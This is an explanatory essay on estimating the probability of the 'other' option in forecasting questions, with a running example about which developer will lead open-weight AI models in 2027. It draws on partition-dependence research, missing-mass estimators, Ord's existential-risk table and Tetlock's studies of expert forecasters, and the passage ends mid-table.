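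In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The experimenters divided each event's possible values into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. The Journalist's Resource, in an article with the same title as the paper, gives an example about the temperature in Münster. In one group, a contract on 20 to 23.9°C traded at 0.354 and a contract on 24°C or more at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. In the other group, a single contract covering both intervals traded at 0.707.

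The average gap was 27 points for financial events, 23 for sports and 15 for weather. If the three prices in each market added up to 100%, these gaps imply a w of roughly 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45, so the traders did no better than most of the individuals in the table. In a longer experiment, 456 players bet over several weeks on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. Their own probability estimates for the separate intervals added up to more than their estimate for the merged interval, by a median of 20 points in basketball and 15 in football.

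The researchers took the rest of their data from existing markets, where no experimenter controlled the options. Prices in 153 markets on economic statistics predicted the figures adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. In data on 6.3 million starts in horse races from 1992 to 2001, bettors rated long shots more highly when fewer horses were running, according to Caltech. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that each of the four results could have another explanation, but argue that no single alternative explains them all. A market price for "other" therefore needs the same scrutiny as a survey answer, especially when the list is short and the remainder is unlikely.

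Asking for a range, such as 10% to 30%, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

### Drafting the options

Since every division pulls the answers somewhere, the author of a question should choose the division deliberately and then measure its effect. A good way to begin is to divide the possibilities by attributes before naming anyone. The values of each attribute have to cover every case, and the easiest way to guarantee this is to define the last value as "anything else". For AI developers, useful attributes are:

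- **Country:** China, the United States, or anywhere else.
- **Type of organization:** a company that mainly builds AI models, a company with another main business, or any other body, such as a university or government laboratory.
- **Weights:** open or closed.

The 2027 question settles the third attribute, which leaves nine combinations of the other two. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai share one combination, and Alibaba is in another. The remaining seven have no named developer. Some are very unlikely to produce a winner, but listing them helps the author see what "another developer" has to cover, including American companies and public laboratories. The phrase also covers rivals in the two occupied combinations, such as MiniMax and Xiaomi.

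Turning the attributes into a chain of yes-or-no questions is riskier, because the detailed tree can look rigorous and still inflate the remainder badly. Suppose the evidence supports a 12% chance of a winner from outside China and, if the winner is Chinese, a 25% chance that it is none of the four. The remainder then deserves 12% + 88% × 25% = 34%. A forecaster with a w of 0.4 would answer 27% and 35%, because each question has only two options and each answer is therefore pulled toward 50%. Those answers combine to 53% instead of 34%.

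Options should also have similar levels of detail. The Good Judgment Open question listed Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic separately but put every Chinese developer into one option. Dividing the probability equally among the options would give the four American companies 67% between them and all of China 17%, only because the question split one country and not the other. Listing only countries, or individual companies from both countries, would avoid this. Some unevenness will remain, because "another developer" is always broader than a company's name.

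The author can then put the question to forecasters in two versions. A random half sees the five options, and the other half sees only "one of these four" and "another developer". Suppose the average forecasts for "another developer" are 29% and 41%. Dividing the 12-point gap by the 30-point difference between the equal shares gives a w of 0.4, and the formula then gives an s of 35%. The estimate of s doesn't depend too heavily on the exact gap. If the second average were 38% or 44%, s would be about 33% or 38%.

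There is also a shortcut that needs no estimate of w. Under the formula, a judgment always falls between the equal share and the share that the evidence supports. An answer of 29% where the equal share is 20% means that the evidence supports more than 29%, and an answer of 41% where the equal share is 50% means that it supports less than 41%. The two versions therefore bracket the right figure. But if both answers are below their equal shares, as with the Decision Analysis Society's 12%, both are too high. (For the society, the formula puts the right figure at about 9%.)

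All of this assumes that forecasters have the relevant possibilities in mind. If nobody remembers Xiaomi in either version, s will be too low, and two answers that agree may both be wrong. For the same reason, the shortcut does not justify cutting a 2% remainder further. Comparing versions also requires enough people to detect a difference. Individual answers in Ding and Feldman's study had standard deviations of 18 to 33 points. With a standard deviation of 20, each group needs about 45 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap.

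### Rules for what counts as "other"

A hasty author might write the 2027 question like this:

> Who will have the best open model at the end of 2027: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or other?

Two careful forecasters could agree about everything likely to happen and still give different answers, because one takes "best" to mean first on Arena and the other takes it to mean most downloaded. The wording also doesn't specify who gets credit for a retrained DeepSeek model, or what happens if Alibaba buys Moonshot. Most of these ambiguities affect whether an outcome counts as a named option or as "other", so the remainder is the hardest probability to interpret.

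A repaired version states the event in full:

> Which developer will have the highest-placed open-weight model on Arena's Text ranking at 12:00 UTC on 31 December 2027? The options are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and another developer. "Another developer" means any other organization in any country, including companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies.

It also needs rules that forecasters can read before they answer:

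- **Open weights.** Anyone can download the full parameters of the ranked version by the deadline, whatever the license says about commercial use.
- **Retrained models.** A model belongs to the organization that carried out the last round of training and released it, even if another company built the original.
- **New names.** A developer keeps its option if it changes its name.
- **Mergers.** If an outside company buys a listed developer, models from the acquired business still count for that developer. If two listed developers merge, a model counts for the one whose model family it continues. If it continues neither family, it counts for whichever of the two ranked higher before the merger.
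- **Departures.** A company founded by former staff of a listed developer is "another developer".
- **Joint projects.** A model that two or more independent organizations release together counts as "another developer", even if one of them is on the list.
- **Ties.** The higher score wins, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release date.
- **Missing data.** If Arena is offline at the deadline, its last ranking from the previous 30 days decides. If there is no such ranking, or it contains no open-weight model, the question is void.

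Other rules would also be reasonable. Authors could credit a company that buys a listed developer, for instance, or give a joint project its own option. But each choice moves probability between outcomes. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the winner will be a retrained model based on a listed developer's work but released by someone else. The rule above puts those six points in the remainder, and the opposite rule would put them in the named options. Authors therefore have to settle the rules before anyone forecasts.

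The same goes for changing the options later. If Xiaomi gets its own option halfway through 2027, "another developer" will cover one fewer company, and its probability will fall even without any news. The author can keep the forecasts comparable over time by continuing to publish the combined probability for Xiaomi and the new remainder.

### Regrouping options for AI models

Software can also give inconsistent probabilities when someone regroups the options. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) tested vision decision models, which take a picture and a multiple-choice question and return a probability for each option. In one example, a small model gave 98% to the correct answer, that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged two of the three options into "upper left or bottom right", the model gave the merged option 31% and chose "center"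 instead.

The researchers tried this on 1,050 questions, which produced 3,427 merged options. On average, the smallest model gave a merged option 11.5 points less than the sum of its parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least five points less than its most likely part had received alone, which is impossible for coherent probabilities. The average shortfall was around nine points for three larger models and 5.4 points for the largest, which has 26 billion parameters.

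The human pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the guitar's fall from 98% to 31%, because with two options left, that pull could only have lowered the probability towards 50%. Noh and colleagues found that the average of the parts' probabilities predicted a merged option's probability better than their sum did, as if the models treated "A or B" as a blend of two answers.

Ordinary training on correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy from 61% to 67% but left the shortfall at 12.3 points. Training the model on regrouped versions of each question, with target probabilities that added up correctly, did help, reducing the average discrepancy between the original and regrouped answers from 14.8 points to 5.8.

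These models were answering questions about pictures, and most were small, so the figures don't carry over to large language models that forecast events. But Noh and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar inconsistencies in yes-or-no questions about text, which is reason enough to give an AI forecaster both versions of a question. Software can also avoid the error by getting a separate answer for each part and adding the answers, but this requires a complete list of the parts, which nobody has for "another developer".

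## Putting a probability on the remainder

A forecaster who has divided the outcomes carefully still has to assign a probability to "another developer". The forecaster can estimate it from the record of earlier lists, from the record of past winners, by adding up the remainder's parts, or by allowing for a mistake in the analysis. These four methods rest on different assumptions and often give different estimates. The counts and probabilities below for the open-weight contest are invented to show how the methods work.

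### Counting earlier misses

Suppose a forecaster finds ten earlier questions about the top open-weight model, each with four named developers and an "other" line, and "other" won three times. The obvious estimate is 3/10, but simple proportions work badly on short records. If "other" had never won, the estimate would be 0%. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, avoids this by adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary success. After s misses in n lists, the probability that the next list will miss is

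(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With three misses in ten lists, this gives (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%. With no misses in ten, it gives 8%.

The rule assumes that every list has the same chance of missing, that the lists are independent once that chance is fixed, and that every value of that chance from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand. Even if all three assumptions hold, ten lists only narrow the true miss rate to between 14% and 56%, with 90% probability.

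The last assumption brings back partition dependence. With no record, the rule gives 50%, because it divides the probability equally between "missed" and "didn't miss". A forecaster who thinks in terms of five options could add one imaginary win for each and get (3 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 27%. The difference shrinks as the record grows. With 30 misses in 100 lists, the two versions give 30.4% and 29.5%.

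Choosing which earlier lists to count can matter more than choosing the formula. If four of the ten questions were about image models, and all three misses were among them, leaving those four out would cut the estimate from 33% to 13%. Lists will also miss less often if they are written a month before the deadline rather than a year before, or if they have eight names rather than four. The forecaster should therefore decide which lists count as similar before looking up who won.

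### Counting first-time winners

A record of past outcomes can also give an estimate, even if nobody listed the possibilities at the time. The missing mass is the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind not seen before. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use the missing mass to estimate how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variation.

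The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) defines the estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If exactly three developers came first only once in 20 past rankings, the estimated probability that the next ranking will be led by a developer that has never come first is 3/20, or 15%.

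Single appearances matter because they show how often a winner was new to the rest of the record. If we remove one of the 20 results, its winner will be missing from the other 19 only if it came first just once. This is true for three of the 20 results, or 15%.

Twenty results are very few for this purpose. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the rule's average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61/n, so the typical error with 20 observations could be up to 17 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take almost 250 observations. These figures assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. AI rankings don't fit that assumption, because this month's leader will often lead next month too.

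Suppose the 20 results come from checking the ranking once a month, and each of the three one-time winners led for a month. Someone who checked twice a month would have seen each of them twice. No developer would appear only once among the 40 results, so the estimate would fall from 15% to 0%, although the history is the same. Recording only changes of leader would fix this, but it leaves fewer observations, and the same developer can never appear twice in a row.

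The rule estimates the chance of a first-time winner, but "another developer" means anyone outside the four names, including former winners. If former winners that aren't on the list held four of the 20 places, they should account for roughly a fifth of the other 85%, or 17 points, which raises the remainder from 15% to 32%. If one of the four named developers has never won, the forecaster also has to subtract its share of the 15%.

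### When the field changes

Both counts rely on the past rate continuing, which is a strong assumption for AI. The rule of succession gives 33% whether the three misses came early or late. Applied to only the latest five lists, it gives 57% if all three misses were among them and 14% if none were. Either split would be weak evidence of a trend, because three misses scattered at random among ten lists would all fall in the same half one time in six.

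Giving the five older lists half weight is a reasonable compromise, and it makes the estimate 42% if the misses were all recent and 26% if they were all old. The same doubt applies to Good–Turing, because a developer's single win three years ago is weak evidence of how easily a newcomer could win now.

It isn't clear whether the changes will raise or lower the miss rate overall. List authors learn from their misses, which should lower it. Z.ai, for example, fell under "Other" in the 2025 market but has its own option in the 2027 question. A growing number of companies releasing strong open-weight models would raise the miss rate. A forecaster who can't tell which effect is larger should widen the range without moving its center.

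### Adding up the parts

Unpacking the remainder uses current knowledge that the counts ignore. The forecaster names the most plausible developers outside the four and gives each a probability, for example:

| Part of "another developer" | Probability |
|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 6% |
| Tencent | 3% |
| Google | 3% |
| MiniMax | 2% |
| OpenAI | 2% |
| Mistral | 2% |
| Anyone still unnamed | 9% |
| Total | 27% |

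The probability for developers still unnamed is hard to estimate, because a forecaster who guesses it may set it too low, repeating the original error of underweighting unlisted outcomes at a more detailed level.

Earlier misses can help the forecaster estimate the last line. Suppose informed people had mentioned two of the three surprise winners as contenders when the lists were written, and nobody had mentioned the third. Unmentioned winners were then half as common as mentioned ones, so if the named parts add up to 18%, the last line gets 9%. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are better than an arbitrary 1%. The forecaster has to check what people wrote at the time, since almost any winner seems easy to name afterwards.

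The method assumes that the separate estimates are accurate enough to add. It usually fails because the total tends to be too high when people judge small probabilities one at a time.

### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Another forecaster studies release schedules and test scores and concludes that "another developer" has a 2% chance. That figure is right only if the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

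P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the analysis has an 80% chance of being sound, and "another developer" has a probability of 2% if it is sound and 20% if it isn't. The overall probability of "another developer" is then 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 5.6%. Four of those 5.6 percentage points come from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken.

The effect is much larger when the probabilities are very small. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

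To estimate P(A), they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. In the AI contest, the theory might be that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models' parameters, the model might be a trend line through Arena scores, and the calculation might be a spreadsheet. If the chances are 90%, 92% and 97%, P(A) is about 80%.

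Real error rates are only a rough guide to these numbers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. Retractions miss many serious flaws, while most spreadsheet errors probably wouldn't change a forecast much.

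Even serious people working on dangerous technologies make large errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the bomb released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

P(X | not A) is harder still to estimate, because the forecaster has to judge what would happen if the best available reasoning were wrong. In the contest example, lowering it from 20% to 5% lowers the answer from 5.6% to 2.6%, and raising it to 50% raises the answer to 11.6%. If similar lists miss 33% of the time, that track record is a sensible substitute for a guess, and the answer becomes 8.3%.

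Extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction therefore matters most for very low estimates. If the analysis had given "another developer" 25%, the same 80% and 20% would have lowered it only to 24%.

Particle colliders provide the most extreme cases. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind that estimate is far greater.

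An earlier paper had put the risk from another collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in its argument, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and their new limit was below one in a trillion per year, which suggests the collider was if anything safer than the original argument had implied.

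Forecasters should apply the formula only once, to the remainder as a whole. With the same 20% and 20%, it adds about four percentage points to any remote possibility, so applying it separately to thirty minor developers would add about 120 points.

### Toby Ord's table of risks

Toby Ord later published estimates for unlisted dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He assigned 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 to "unforeseen" risks from human activity, and 1 in 50 to "other" risks from human activity. The last two add up to about five percentage points, more than a quarter of the sum of all the risks in his table.

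"Other" covers dangers that somebody has described but that have no line of their own. Keeping these separate from unforeseen dangers is useful because a critic can argue about the described ones one by one, which nobody can do with the unforeseen ones.

The numbers are personal judgments. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". On that reading, 1 in 30 could mean anything from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

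Estimating the risk from humanity's track record gives a far lower figure. Humans have survived for roughly 2,000 centuries, so the rule of succession gives a 0.05% chance of extinction from any cause in the next one. But the technologies behind most of Ord's total didn't exist for nearly all of that time, and the record would show survival whatever the risk had been, because no one would be left to observe an extinction.

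A better objection is that if unforeseen technological risks were this large, smaller disasters of the same kind should already be common. This is a good reason to doubt that today's technology carries a large unforeseen risk. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the risk from technologies that nobody has built yet, which Ord's estimate also has to cover.

### Weighing evidence against "something else"

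Philosophers of science call the remainder the catch-all hypothesis, and some of them doubt that it can have a definite probability at all. Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. For listed hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, a remainder R and evidence E,

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ)P(Hₙ) + P(E | R)P(R)].

The argument then runs as follows:

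1. Updating any hypothesis on the list requires the whole denominator, including its last term.
2. The last term contains P(E | R), the probability of the evidence if none of the listed hypotheses is true.
3. Only a reasonably specific hypothesis implies a definite probability for the evidence.
4. The remainder isn't specific, because it includes ideas that nobody has had yet.
5. P(E | R) is therefore unknown, and so is the updated probability of every hypothesis, listed or not.

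*G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which two statisticians disagreed about the probability of unlisted hypotheses. Leonard Savage thought that anyone could complete a list by adding "something else", and that its probability was usually very small. George Barnard asked how likely a penny would be to land heads if "something else" were true. Dennis Lindley, another statistician, called the probability of new hypotheses ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity. Barnard replied that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

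*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how much can depend on the missing number. A food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five tests come back positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is clean and about 1 in 3,000 if it is dirty, so an inspector who began with even odds is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. Then the inspector realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would have guaranteed five positives.

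Suppose the inspector had set aside 1% for "something else" and split the rest equally between clean and dirty. If "something else" made five positives certain, its probability would rise to 98% after the tests. If it made them impossible, its probability would fall to zero. The label "something else" doesn't specify how likely five positives would be, so the inspector can't use it to choose a figure from zero to 98%.

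Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the argument and assign the catch-all no numerical probability, as the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970. They also relate their view to later work by Wesley Salmon. Listed hypotheses can still be compared, because the unknown denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another. For example, the inspector can conclude that a dirty kitchen is over three million times more likely than a clean one. But every conclusion is now conditional on the truth being on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal loses a standard guarantee that a reasoner's beliefs will eventually match the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of it.

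This solution works well for comparing theories, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model also needs to know how likely serious harm is. The company can't work that out from a ranking of the four harms on its list.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to think that the remainder is often large. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* summarizes his argument, scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported an unconceived theory just as well. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes', then to Newton's, then to today's, and at each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

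### Estimating failures without describing them

Stanford's argument also suggests a reply to the objection about the catch-all. Stanford draws a conclusion about unknown theories from how often earlier scientists missed one, without having to describe the theories being missed today. Similarly, a forecaster who finds that three in ten past lists omitted the outcome that occurred can put the chance that the next list will do the same at about 30%.

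So far, the reply gives only P(R), the remainder's probability before new evidence, but the objection was about P(E | R). A forecaster can sometimes avoid estimating P(E | R) by counting only the past lists that came with similar evidence. Suppose that in four of the ten earlier contests an unlisted developer was close to first place three months before the deadline, and that the winner was missing from three of those four lists and from none of the other six. The rule of succession then gives a 67% chance of an unlisted winner when an unlisted developer is close and 13% when none is. These are direct estimates of P(R | E), the updated probability, and they don't require guessing who the unlisted winner would be.

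This method leaves a much smaller sample and works only for evidence that has come up before. The food inspector could use it if other inspectors had kept records of what caused a run of positive tests, but a physicist with a completely new kind of result has no such records.

Past failures can also mislead if people have become better at searching. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, makes this objection to Stanford. Let p be the share of theories of some type that have no equally supported rival, and s the chance that scientists would have found a rival if there was one. If they have found none, the probability that there is none is

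1 / [1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)].

With p at 0.2 and s at 0.9, this is 71%. For threat models, suppose 80% of draft lists omit a serious danger. If a review that would catch an omission nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance that the list omits a serious danger falls to 29%. If the review would catch an omission only half the time, the chance is 67%.

Dellsén offers four signs of a powerful search: a subject that people find easy to think about, openness to alternatives, a large and skilled community, and a long time spent looking. The developer of a new AI model may have skilled reviewers, but they have had little time to study it. Dellsén's formula is most useful when someone has measured s, for instance by leaving known items out of a list and counting how many the reviewers find.

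The miss rate also depends on who drew up the lists. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the criticism that individual scientists can miss an alternative without science as a whole missing it. Similarly, if one person drew up each of the ten earlier lists and a panel of twenty drew up the new one, the old miss rate is probably too high for the new list.

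In *Vindication*, Shimony doubted that anyone could justify scientific reasoning from its record of success without "enormous extrapolations", since most scientific laws go far beyond any finite set of data. Forecasts of contests between AI developers are easier to justify this way, because each contest ends on a date and has a known winner. The reply therefore works well for questions like the 2027 contest, if enough similar lists exist. It is much weaker for a threat model, where harm may never have occurred or may have gone unnoticed, and weakest for the line in Ord's table that covers unforeseen risks.

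### Reporting a range

The four methods have now given four estimates for "another developer":

| Method | Estimate | After the adjustments above |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier misses | 33% | 26–42%, depending on whether the misses were old or recent |
| First-time winners | 15% | 32%, with former winners that aren't on the list |
| Sum of the parts | 27% | 27% |
| Flawed analysis | 5.6% | 8.3%, with the past miss rate as the fallback |

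The average of the middle column, 20%, would be a poor summary. The 15% is for a different event because it excludes former winners. The 5.6% depends mostly on the forecaster's confidence in an analysis that began at 2%, and the record does little to justify that much confidence. The analysis deserves little weight unless it contains strong evidence not reflected in the counts, such as a large lead for the four named companies.

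A forecaster might then report 30%, with a range from 15% to 45%. The range is wider than the spread of the three better estimates because those estimates aren't independent. The miss rate came from the same ten lists that helped set the "still unnamed" line, so a mistake about those lists would affect both. Most scoring rules take a single number, for which the forecaster can use 30%, but a reader deciding how far to rely on the forecast needs the range and the reason for it.

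The probabilities of the named developers should change when the remainder changes. The easiest way to show this is to report them on the condition that one of the four wins, as Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach suggests, and to give the remainder separately. If DeepSeek has a 30% chance on that condition, its overall chance is 21% with a remainder of 30%, and between 17% and 26% across the whole range of remainders. Someone who thinks the remainder is 10% can keep the forecaster's comparison of the four companies and recalculate DeepSeek's overall chance as 27%.

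## Checking the estimate against the record of expert forecasters

The 30% estimate for "another developer" came partly from adding up probabilities for a list of companies. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political forecasting since the 1980s, had experts in world politics work through similar lists. Their answers became less coherent, and the effect was largest for the most open-minded experts.

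### Peaceful and violent endings in 1962

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics how easily history could have gone differently. One study covered the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war before settling peacefully. Sixty-four experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and more violent endings had been. Some judged the violent endings as a single class, while others gave a probability for each of six parts of that class.

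Every possible ending was either peaceful or violent, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. Tetlock and Lebow also measured the experts' need for closure, which is how strongly a person wants a definite answer to an open question.

| Experts | Total, violent endings as one class | Total, violent endings in six parts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for closure | 1.12 | 1.38 | 0.26 |
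| Others | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.14 |

Unpacking didn't account for all of the excess, since even the experts who judged only two classes gave totals above 1. But it added almost twice as much to the totals of the open-minded experts as to those of the others. A study of the West's rise to world dominance had a similar result, with totals of 1.41 after unpacking and 1.09 without it.

This is probably because a person who enjoys imagining alternatives can find a believable story for each of the six violent endings. An expert who firmly believes a theory, for example that nuclear weapons make great powers too cautious to fight, can dismiss all six at once. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts committed to such theories were also more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently.

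The open-minded experts did too little pruning, which means going back over the imagined scenarios and cutting the ones that don't hold up. A scenario can fail because its first event was very unlikely, because that event wouldn't have led to the outcome, or because other forces would have pushed history back to its actual course. Long scenarios deserve the most suspicion, since every step has to happen. A scenario with four steps, each with a 50% chance, has only about a 6% chance overall, however vivid it is.

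Still, the more coherent experts weren't necessarily more accurate. A wrong theory can produce probabilities that add up perfectly. All the experts also knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, and people tend to see a known outcome as more inevitable than it looked at the time. Unpacking the violent endings works against that tendency. But the crisis happened only once, so the study can't show which group's probability of war was more accurate.

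### Forecasts about Canada and Japan

Tetlock tried the same exercise on real forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on almost 20 years of predictions by political and economic experts. The experts he classed as foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, generally forecast better than those he classed as hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

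In one exercise, which Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, while Quebec was debating independence. Their probabilities added up to 1.0 when they answered the basic question. After they worked through branching scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the average total rose to 1.58. The foxes' total rose to 2.09, so more than half of the probability they assigned was surplus.

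Tetlock could also check the accuracy of these forecasts, because their outcomes were known. According to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the scenario exercises, which covered Canada and the Japanese economy, led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialized in the topic were the worst affected. Tetlock then had the experts adjust their probabilities to add up to 1, but this didn't bring the foxes back to where they had started. Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

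Canada did not break up, so any method that raised the probability of a breakup would have looked bad there, though the same method might have looked good for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two topics are too few to settle the matter. The totals of 1.58 and 2.09 are stronger evidence because they would have been wrong whatever happened.

The wider record supports starting from past frequencies. In an earlier version of a paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and co-authors recall that the experts in the book had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. This is a reason to base the estimate of the remainder on how often earlier lists missed what happened, and then adjust it using the sum of the parts.

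The published version, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), reports that the experts' advantage grew when forecasters were asked to suppose that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022. The advantage disappeared when they were asked to suppose that a nuclear war had occurred before 2022. Expertise may therefore help least with the large breaks from experience that forecasters often leave off their lists.

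### Why rescaling isn't enough

Forecasters usually correct probabilities that add up to more than 100% by dividing each one by the total. Suppose an expert on the missile crisis gives peace a 60% chance and violent endings, judged as one class, a 52% chance. (These figures are invented, but their total of 112% matches the open-minded group's.) Rescaling lowers peace to 54% and violence to 46%.

If the expert now judges the violent endings in six parts that add up to 0.78, and leaves peace at 0.60, the total is 1.38. Rescaling gives peace 43% and violence 57%, so violence becomes the more likely outcome although the expert has learned nothing new about 1962. Rescaling takes 0.17 from peace and 0.21 from violence, even though nearly all of the new surplus came from the violent endings.

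A better procedure has three steps:

1. **Unpack both sides equally.** The expert also divides peace into six parts, such as a public deal, a secret deal and a Soviet withdrawal without a deal. Suppose these add up to 0.84. Rescaling at this point would give peace 52%.
2. **Prune both sides.** The expert applies the same tests to every scenario. Suppose this cuts peace to 0.70 and violence to 0.48.
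3. **Rescale.** The total is 1.18, so peace gets 59% and violence 41%.

The noise model of Costello and Watts shows why the first step matters. Suppose the correct probability of peace is 60% and the chance of misreading a remembered case is 4%. Rescaling the estimates to total 100% gives peace 49% if only violence is split into six parts, and 57% if both sides are. Splitting both sides equally removes most of the error but pulls the answer slightly towards 50%, because it inflates both sides by about the same amount, whichever is likelier.

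Pruning gives the forecaster plenty of freedom to reach a preferred answer, so it's safer to write down the reason for each cut and to make the cuts before calculating how they change the final probability.

Rescaling causes a different problem when the list has no entry for unlisted outcomes. A forecaster might give the named outcomes a total of 90% because something else could happen. Rescaling them to 100% would erase the 10% left for everything else.

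Rescaling can work well when the list of options is complete and the options are equally detailed. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked intelligence analysts to judge which of four invented tribes a person belonged to. Analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard method for weighing evidence against several explanations, were slightly less accurate and less coherent than untrained analysts, and unpacking affected both groups. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then averaged across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. Part of that reduction came from the averaging, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rescaling alone.

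### What superforecasters do better

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency funded forecasting tournaments on world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, collected more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions and called the top 2% or so of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". The most accurate forecasters in these tournaments tended to revise their forecasts often and in small steps.

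Superforecasters are also more coherent in at least one relevant way. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes a test in which some people judged the chance that Syria's Assad government would fall within three months, and others judged the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%, so their estimates hardly depended on the length of the period. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, and the second figure is fairly close to the 28% that 15% in three months would imply for six if the risk were constant. Mellers and colleagues (2017) found in *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* that superforecasters did as well as or better than other forecasters and students on several laboratory tests of coherence.

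No published study appears to have tested the probabilities superforecasters give to "other", either for coherence or against how often "other" comes true. Tournament scores are a poor substitute because they mostly measure how well people divide probability among outcomes that somebody else has listed. A good record in geopolitics also doesn't guarantee one in AI, where superforecasters have underestimated progress.

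Training might help. Collins's *Better forecasting* reports that less than an hour of training each year improved the accuracy of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project by about 10%. The scenario version taught people to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make sure their probabilities added up to 100%. That resembles unpacking followed by rescaling, and it didn't do the harm that Tetlock saw in the Canadian exercise. But the training combined many lessons, so we can't tell how much this lesson contributed.

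### Total risk and the sum of named causes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023, comes closer to a test of the remainder. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from several named causes, and also from any cause at all. The median answers were:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
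|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
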